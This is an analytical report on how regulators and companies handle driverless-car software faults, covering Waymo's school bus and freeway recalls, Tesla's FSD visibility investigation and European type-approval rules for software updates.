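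The recall numbers cannot be added together, because the recalls largely cover the same cars. These numbers are also a poor measure of how serious a fault is. Every car with the same software has the same defect, so a single incident can lead to a recall of the whole fleet.

The recall over hand signals followed a collision. According to The Straits Times, a Waymo car was obeying an officer's directions when something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, almost two weeks before it filed the recall, so the old version was no longer in use by the time the public could read about the defect. The report could not show whether the new version handled a hidden officer correctly.

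### California's bar on freeway driving

Companies need a state permit to run driverless cars in California, and the state can withdraw it, a power NHTSA lacks. According to Freedom Bunker, rules adopted on 28 April 2026 also let the DMV restrict part of a company's operation without withdrawing the permit.

The DMV used this power on 11 November, when it barred Waymo from operating or testing cars without a human driver on any freeway in the state. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reports that the DMV based its decision on two incidents. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a construction zone. The next day, another tried to get past California Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in every market where it offered them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

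The incident with the patrol cars may show a limit of the June remedy. That update improved how cars responded to emergency vehicles, but only when a car detected that it might be in a construction zone. On 6 November, officers were slowing traffic so that workers could clear debris, and several officers had to block the Waymo with their cars. If the improvement depended on detecting a construction zone, it probably would not have applied there. Guan and Li's gated correction carries the same risk of not applying when it is needed.

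The California DMV will lift its restriction only when Waymo demonstrates that it has corrected the problems. CBS News reports that Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road. The DMV has not published a pass mark or a list of tests. After the federal recall in June, by contrast, Waymo decided for itself when its cars were ready to return to freeways.

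### When a restriction is the best available fix

Waymo restricted its service in April, May and November because it could do so within hours, while new software took weeks or longer. The effect of a restriction is also easy to predict. A car that stays off freeways cannot enter a closed freeway lane, and its driving on city streets does not change.

A restriction works better when the operator can reliably tell where the danger is. Freeways are mapped and stay in place, but floods appear and spread within hours, and a construction zone may open overnight without anyone telling the robotaxi company. Excluding all freeways, as Waymo did, is cruder than excluding only those with roadworks, but much safer. Waymo's April measures already included better information about planned closures, and its cars still entered roadworks again in May.

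Losing freeways also makes the service worse. Engadget points out that it could change robotaxis' routes and make rides longer and more expensive. Waymo could accept these drawbacks because it still provided more than half a million trips a week on other roads. A company whose cars drove mainly on freeways would have had a stronger reason to argue that its software was good enough.

A restriction doesn't show whether the underlying fault has been fixed. While Waymo's driverless cars are off the freeways, they provide no data on how a new version handles cones at 65 mph, so Waymo is continuing freeway tests with trained specialists behind the wheel. If a specialist takes over before a closed lane, engineers still have to work out what the car would have done, perhaps by simulating the rest of the drive, as Waymo does with other takeovers.

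### NHTSA's doubts about Tesla's visibility warning

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system relies entirely on cameras, so glare, fog or dust can stop it from detecting the road properly. In 2021, Tesla added software that is supposed to recognize when this happens and warn the driver. This software has the same problem as other runtime checks, because it has to judge from the camera images whether those images are good enough.

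NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's FSD software in October 2024, after four crashes in poor visibility. In March 2026, when the count had reached nine crashes, one of them fatal, it moved to an engineering analysis. This is a more detailed investigation that typically precedes a recall, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. The analysis covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles. Electrek counted it as the third investigation of FSD under way at the time. Another concerns traffic violations by cars using the system, such as running red lights.

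Tesla had already tried to correct the warning. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), in June 2024 Tesla submitted its report on a fatal crash that had happened seven months earlier, and it began developing an update the next day. When NHTSA closed its preliminary evaluation almost two years later, it still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

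Tesla's own analysis suggests that the update might have affected only three of the nine crashes if it had been in the cars at the time. It might not have prevented even those three, since an earlier warning may still come too late for the driver to brake.

NHTSA wrote that the available data raise concerns about the warning software both as Tesla first released it and as later updated. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system gave an alert only immediately before impact or not at all. In Tesla's responses, the agency found more crashes in similar conditions, and in each one the system had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

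Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying all relevant crashes uniformly, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. This makes the update harder to judge, because if Tesla cannot reliably find crashes in poor visibility, a fall in the number it finds after an update may only reflect changes in how it searches.

### What an investigation can ask for

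The engineering analysis lets NHTSA demand much of what a Part 573 report omits. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, NHTSA notes that Tesla's internal documents often use "regressions" as a measure of performance. It asks how Tesla defines the term, whether the definition has changed, and what comparisons Tesla has made between versions.

A company can change its regression count without changing the software, by redefining "regression". Suppose an update makes the warning appear one second later in fog but still before a crash. Such cases count as regressions if the term covers any delayed warning, but not if it covers only missed warnings. NHTSA therefore also asks Tesla how it calculates each measure it uses to compare versions.

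In the letter, NHTSA asks for the software version in each crash and whether particular updates were installed. One of these is a capability Tesla calls direct photon counting, which it presented in an April 2025 earnings call as a breakthrough that eliminated the effect of glare on the cameras. NHTSA wants the test results behind this claim, the hardware and software versions that have the capability, and Tesla's assessment of whether it would have helped in each crash.

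The agency also asks how long the system takes to recognise fog or glare after it comes into view, and how long it then takes to alert the driver. At 30 m/s (67 mph), a car travels 30 m during each second of delay. Investigators could use these times to tell whether an update had given drivers time to react or had only made an alert more likely. They could also compare crash rates before and after updates, using the monthly mileage that Tesla must supply for each driving mode.

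Investigations are slow, however. NHTSA sent this letter more than 20 months after it opened the preliminary evaluation, and two years after Tesla began work on the update. Tesla can release many new versions in that time, so the agency may finish assessing one version after most cars have switched to another.

### Approval before release in Europe

European countries use type approval, in which a national authority must approve a vehicle type before the manufacturer can sell it. Tesla applied to the Dutch authority, RDW, for exemptions from UN Regulation 171. RDW approved the system in April 2026 under Article 39 of the EU's type-approval regulation.

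Article 39 puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer, which has to explain why its technology is incompatible with the existing rules, describe the effects on safety, and submit test results showing that the vehicle is at least as safe as those rules require. A US manufacturer would not have to submit these results before release. But the company submits them only to the authority, so outside researchers may be no better able to check them.

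An approval that one country grants under Article 39 is provisional and applies only in that country until the European Commission authorises it for the whole EU, after a vote by a committee of representatives from the member states. Other countries may choose to accept the provisional approval in the meantime. If the Commission refuses, the authority that granted the approval must revoke it six months later.

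The European Transport Safety Council complains that this process is closed to the public. The complaint has some merit because the system keeps changing, so representatives who vote on test results from one version are also deciding whether to trust how RDW and Tesla will handle later versions.

UN Regulation 156 governs those later versions. A manufacturer must keep track of which software is in which vehicle, assess whether each update affects an approved system, and document its checks. If an update affects whether the vehicle meets the terms of its approval, the manufacturer must go back to the authority before releasing it. Such rules should spare regulators NHTSA's problem of not knowing which cars have an important safety update.

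It is difficult to decide which updates need a new assessment. With ordinary software, a company can often show that a change to the navigation screen cannot affect the brakes, but it cannot show that retraining a driving network to correct one behaviour will leave the others unchanged. Regulation 156 requires the company to assess the effects of an update but sets no minimum retention rate or maximum number of negative flips, so the authority has to decide how much evidence is enough.

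RDW approved Tesla's lower speed margin in November 2026, an example of the process working for a simple change. An inspector can check a cap like this by setting the margin and measuring the car's speed. Checking a network retrained to wait for cyclists would require many more tests.

Regulation 171 also requires manufacturers to monitor their systems on the road and report safety-critical events to the authority. This can reveal faults that the approval tests missed, if the manufacturer can find the relevant events in its data. Tesla told NHTSA that it had trouble doing this for crashes in poor visibility.

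### Tesla's fleet comparisons

Tesla reports 55–75% fewer hard-cornering events for cars using its system than for manually driven Teslas. The company cautions that the comparison does not adjust for weather or traffic density, and either could make a large difference.

Suppose cars have one such event per 1,000 km in dense traffic and four on open roads, whether a person or the system is driving. Drivers find dense traffic tiring, so it accounts for 80% of the distance they cover with the system, compared with 30% of the distance they drive themselves.

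| | Share in dense traffic | Events per 1,000 km |
|---|---|---|
| System driving | 80% | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6 |
| Person driving | 30% | 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 4 = 3.1 |

The system appears to have 48% fewer events, although it corners exactly as a person does in the same traffic. The two groups of trips may actually differ less than this, or they may differ in the opposite direction, which would hide part of a real improvement. Tesla could reduce the uncertainty by comparing trips on the same roads in similar weather and traffic.

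Even a perfectly adjusted comparison with human drivers would not show whether an update had caused a regression. If one version had 75% fewer events than human drivers and the next had 55% fewer, both would look better than human drivers, but the new version would have 80% more events than the old one. Regulators need figures for each software version to detect that, and NHTSA has now asked Tesla for such figures for its visibility warning.

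## What happened when Waymo's school bus fix met the road?

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a stopped school bus, then drove on while the bus's stop arm, a sign that swings out from its side, was still out. Waymo later identified this as the first known event caused by a software release from the previous month. It updated every affected car within eight weeks, but its cars kept passing stopped school buses.

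### A harmless feature and a new way of predicting

Waymo explained the fault to the regulator in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars already had features that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. On 20 August 2025, Waymo released software that changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do, and it had deployed the software widely by mid-September. After this change, a car yielding to a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, then drive on to clear the path while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

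Suppose the car makes room whenever it predicts a more than 50% chance that the bus wants to move. With invented predictions, the release might have had these effects:

| Situation | Old prediction | New prediction | Old behaviour | New behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus waiting to pull out, signals off | 40% | 80% | blocks the bus | makes room |
| Children boarding, stop arm out | 30% | 60% | stays still | drives past the bus |

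The new predictions improve the first case but cause a negative flip in the second, even though nobody changed the feature that makes room. This is an example of entanglement between modules. An engineer who tested the prediction module alone might have seen only an improvement.

Waymo says the fault appeared only with the August release, which would make it a regression in the strict sense. The company has not published a comparison of the old and new versions on the same encounters, so its statement is the only evidence that the old version remained stopped.

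Waymo also did not state which parts of the software were learned. The prediction module probably was, since Waymo describes training its components together, but the feature for priority vehicles could have been hand-written. Waymo says the updated software no longer prioritises getting out of the way over staying still for a school bus with its signals on. Engineers could have made this change by reordering a list of priorities, like the one in the University of Waterloo car, or by retraining. The case is therefore good evidence of how changing one module can disrupt another's behaviour, but weaker evidence about editing or retraining a network.

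### Eight weeks from the first event to the last update

Waymo found the event of 22 September through its own monitoring. On the same day, someone in Atlanta filmed a Waymo car driving around a school bus. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car came from a side street on the bus's right and stopped. It then drove across the front of the bus, near children getting off, and down the other side past the stop arm. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE25013, on 17 October. It reasoned that similar incidents had probably happened before, because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week.

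Waymo gave CBS News a different explanation for the Atlanta incident from the one in its recall report. According to *Federal agency investigating how Waymos handle stopped school buses after viral incident*, the company said the car could not see the bus's lights or stop sign while turning. That would make it a fault of perception rather than priorities.

In October, Waymo's engineers investigated a rise in the rate at which its cars were passing school buses and found the fault from the August release. On 30 October, a safety committee approved a hotfix, an urgent update outside the normal release schedule. Waymo installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November, after what the recall report calls "successful validation". The report gives no details of the tests. If Waymo replayed the recorded events and the new version kept the car stopped in all of them, that would show the hotfix worked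 for those events, but it would not test for cars failing to detect the lights.

On 20 November, lawyers for the Austin Independent School District told Waymo that the district had recorded 19 illegal passes that school year (Austin ISD, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066*, 2025). Five came after Waymo had assured the district, in a letter of 5 November, that software updates were in place. In one of them, a car drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the bus was still in the road.

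Waymo had only begun installing the hotfix on 5 November, so some of the cars in those five cases may still have had the old software. That makes the cases weaker evidence against the hotfix than they appear, but they do show that Waymo reassured the district too early.

The district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3:00 to 7:00 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Waymo refused, although it restricted its service for floods and freeway roadworks the following year. On 24 November, NHTSA sent Waymo an email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), asking whether the company had stopped or planned to stop driving at those times.

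Waymo's safety board decided on 2 December to issue a recall, after reviewing how often human drivers improperly pass school buses. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company considered its recent fixes sufficient and would not suspend service near schools. Waymo filed the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December. The recall made no further changes to the cars because its remedy was the software Waymo had finished installing on 17 November.

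### Why the counts differ

The published counts measure different things. Waymo's count comes from its recall report, and Austin's first count comes from the district's letter. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) gives Austin's next count and Atlanta's first. The January figures for Austin come from School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, and those for Atlanta come from Blad (2026), *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*.

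| Who counted | When | Count | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 10 December 2025 | 12 | Citations it linked to the August fault |
| Austin schools | 20 November 2025 | 19 | Illegal passes since the school year began |
| Austin schools | 1 December 2025 | 20 | The same |
| Austin schools | mid-January 2026 | 24 | The same |
| Atlanta schools | early December 2025 | 6 | Cases known to the schools |
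| Atlanta schools | late January 2026 | 9 | Cases since May 2025 |

Waymo's figure is lower than Austin's mainly because it covers a single fault. All 12 citations fall between 25 September and 14 November. By the time Waymo filed its report, Austin alone had recorded 20 violations, so Waymo had not linked at least eight of them to the August release. Some of these may have happened before most cars received that release, since Austin's count starts in August. Atlanta's count starts in May, and any cases from that spring must have had another cause.

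Austin's figure is higher than Atlanta's at least partly because Austin films more. The district has cameras on all 519 of its buses. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, software flags possible violations, staff at the camera company filter them, and district police decide which ones deserve a citation. In Atlanta, reports depend on someone witnessing a violation, as Koopman points out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*. The same problem could go unreported in a city with neither cameras nor alert bystanders.

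Austin's count is the best public evidence on whether the hotfix worked, because the cameras were in place before and after it. The district calculated an average of 1.5 violations a week up to 20 November. The 20th citation came after that, followed by violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, for a total of 24. Federal investigators also mention one on 14 January, which may be a 25th.

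That makes five or six violations in about eight weeks. If schools were closed for three of those weeks, the old rate would have produced seven or eight. A difference this small could easily be chance. Waymo told The Independent that it had seen "material improvement" since the update (*Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows*). Austin's numbers can't be used to confirm or refute this, but violations did continue after the update.

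### Testing with Austin's buses

In early December, the district offered Waymo its buses and a car park for further tests. Waymo brought two cars, and the district supplied seven buses from different manufacturers. For four hours, district staff did whatever Waymo's team asked. Waymo described the session as data collection on "various light patterns and conditions".

In the recall report, Waymo blamed a car's decision to get out of the way. Recording more light patterns would do little to correct that, but it would help a car that had trouble telling whether a bus's signals were on. Waymo therefore seems to have suspected a second problem, in perception, within weeks of finishing the hotfix.

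Kris Hafezizadeh, the district's head of transportation, told School Transportation News that there were two or three more violations after the session. The data may still have been useful, since Waymo was still reviewing what it had learned in January and there is no sign that the cars had received new software based on the session. The four-hour session in a car park also lacked much of what makes a real bus stop difficult, such as traffic in several lanes or a lorry that hides the stop arm.

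### A wrong answer from a remote worker

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents but cannot order recalls, opened inquiry HWY26FH007 in January 2026. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings on an incident in Austin on 12 January.

At about 7:55 on a clear morning, a school bus stopped to pick up students on a street with two through lanes in each direction. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle went by before the worker answered "No". The Waymo car and the vehicle behind it then drove past the bus while the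 stop arms were still out, without a crash.

The November hotfix was meant for cars that leave because they are blocking a priority vehicle. Nothing in the preliminary findings suggests that this car left for that reason. It stopped, waited for an answer and acted on it, so even perfectly correcting the August fault might have made no difference.

The worker's mistake may be only part of the explanation. The software needed help to recognise flashing lights and two extended stop arms in daylight, and one person's answer was enough for it to go. The NTSB has not determined the cause, and it has not published what the worker could see or how long the answer took.

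A software change could help with part of this by keeping the car stopped whenever its own sensors detect an extended stop arm, whatever the remote worker answers. But Waymo may also have to change the workers' training, the video they receive or the wording of the question. A test suite that runs only the driving software would miss such failures, so testers would need to include cases in which the remote worker is wrong.

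Rare mistakes by workers could matter in a large fleet. Blad quotes Waymo's chief safety officer as saying that the company's cars handle thousands of school bus encounters a week. Suppose there are 5,000, the cars request help in 2% of them, and workers answer 1% of those requests with a mistake that lets the car pass the bus. One car a week would then pass a bus on bad advice, even if the software never made that mistake itself.

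In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), dated 3 December, NHTSA had already told Waymo to explain the role of remote assistance around school buses and the criteria the software or a worker uses to decide that a car may proceed. Waymo's answers are not among the published evidence.

### Koopman's criticism of Waymo's validation

Philip Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, argues in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that two failed fixes make it impossible to trust Waymo's validation, even for problems the company has specifically tried to correct. Outsiders should therefore ask for concrete evidence before they believe that the next fix works.

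Koopman's count of two attempts is wrong because it treats the November update and the December recall as separate, when they were the same software. His criticism still holds, because the hotfix passed Waymo's validation and the cars were driving past school buses again within weeks. Either the tests did not cover the remaining failures, or Waymo knew about those failures and considered them acceptable. In June 2026, after the flooding and freeway incidents, Koopman's *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* described all three cases as quick fixes followed by more incidents.

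Koopman also objects that Waymo's explanation does not match the videos. The recall report describes cars that yield and then leave too early, but many of the cars in the videos never visibly stopped or even slowed down. Hafezizadeh similarly said that Waymo's cars treat a school bus like a stop sign and that some do not stop at all. The Independent describes a video from 19 December in which a car appears to slow without stopping while an adult and a child cross in front of it. These accounts are evidence of more than one fault.

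Koopman also suggests that Waymo's move towards end-to-end machine learning caused the trouble, but presents this as speculation. The recall report identifies a change in prediction but does not specify the kind of software involved.

Koopman proposes treating stopped school buses as outside the cars' operational design domain until Waymo can show it has solved the problem. Waymo could keep its cars off the roads at school hours or away from bus stops, whose locations and times school districts publish. Unlike the hotfix, this would have worked regardless of what caused the problem.

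### Were human drivers worse?

Waymo responded to the criticism by telling FOX 7 Austin that its cars have 12 times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers do. That figure covers driving in general, so the cars could crash much less overall and still pass school buses more often than human drivers. On school buses, the company said only that it was "invested in demonstrating" better performance than human drivers. Koopman notes that this falls short of claiming to have achieved it.

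Koopman divides 24 violations by Waymo's roughly 200 cars in Austin and gets 12%. For human drivers, Koopman estimates about 1%, based on some 7,000 violations in an area with about 700,000 residents. But a robotaxi spends far more of the day on the road than a private car. If each robotaxi met six times as many school buses as a private car, the gap would shrink from a factor of 12 to a factor of 2. Koopman calls the calculation rough, and it is too rough to show that Waymo's cars were worse than human drivers.

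Repeat offences are harder for Waymo to explain. An Austin police official told FOX 7 Austin that about 98% of people cited in the first semester did not receive a second citation. Waymo's fleet kept receiving citations. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because it counts 200 cars with the same software as one driver, and together they have many more chances to reoffend. But shared software should also help, since one successful correction reaches every car.

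A fair comparison between Waymo and human drivers would divide each group's violations by the number of stopped school buses it encountered. Human drivers also commit this violation: on 12 January, five of the six vehicles that passed the bus were ordinary passenger vehicles. Waymo's safety board reviewed human rates before deciding on the recall, and NHTSA has asked how many stopped school buses each Waymo car has encountered, but neither has published the figures.

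### The recall query and Waymo's reply

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, which covers 2,895 vehicles and replaces the preliminary evaluation. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency's reason, that "a majority of incidents" came after the remedy date of 17 November 2025. The query is not a finding that the fix failed, and NHTSA is trying to determine what caused the later incidents.

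The public counts cannot explain that majority. Nearly all of Austin's first 19 violations came before the remedy was complete, and only five or six are known from the two months afterwards. Atlanta's count rose by three between early December and late January, but some of those violations may have happened earlier. NHTSA must therefore be counting other incidents, presumably including some that Waymo reported. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), the agency lists eight citations from Austin but keeps Waymo's count and the total confidential.

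The weekly rate of incidents could have fallen even if most of them happened after the remedy. Most of the fleet had the faulty release for about nine weeks, while almost a year passed between the remedy and the query. If NHTSA knew of 100 incidents, 40 before the remedy and 60 after it, the rate would have fallen from 4.4 a week to 1.2. The rate per encounter would have fallen further if the fleet was meeting more buses each week after the remedy.

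Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). If that record is complete, it is stronger evidence of improvement than anything from the previous winter. Roughly 20 school weeks passed between the end of March and the query. Even at one violation every two weeks, Austin's cameras would have caught about ten on average, and the chance of catching none would be less than 1 in 10,000.

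However, the lack of citations does not show that the violations stopped, since the first known event, in September 2025, led to no citation either. Waymo may also have kept its cars away from buses, which would reduce citations without improving the driving. Citations continued into 2026, which suggests that the November hotfix was not enough and that some later change ended them. Waymo has not said what that change was.

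### Three explanations for the later incidents

The hotfix may have only partly corrected the August fault. A car might still have driven off to make room for a bus in situations that Waymo had not tested. The videos in which a car slows down and then continues are consistent with this, but no published evidence connects a later incident with that fault. The 12 citations that Waymo linked to it end on 14 November, just before the hotfix reached the last cars. This is consistent with a successful correction, but Waymo decided which citations to include.

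The evidence for other faults is better. Waymo said that the car in Atlanta could not see the signals, and the car in Austin on 12 January left after a remote worker gave it a wrong answer. The cars that never slowed down also do not match the recall report's description. If several faults cause the same dangerous behaviour, a fix for one can work as intended and still leave children at risk from the others.

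Better reporting probably explains part of NHTSA's majority. After October 2025, Waymo was under investigation, the press was following the story, and in December the agency required the company to search its records for any pass of a stopped school bus, whatever the cause. But the same cameras had been running in Austin since 2024, so better reporting can't explain the later violations there, which were real failures by cars that had already received the remedy.

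To tell these explanations apart, NHTSA could group the incidents by cause and software version, then divide the number in each group by the number of stopped school buses that cars running that version encountered.
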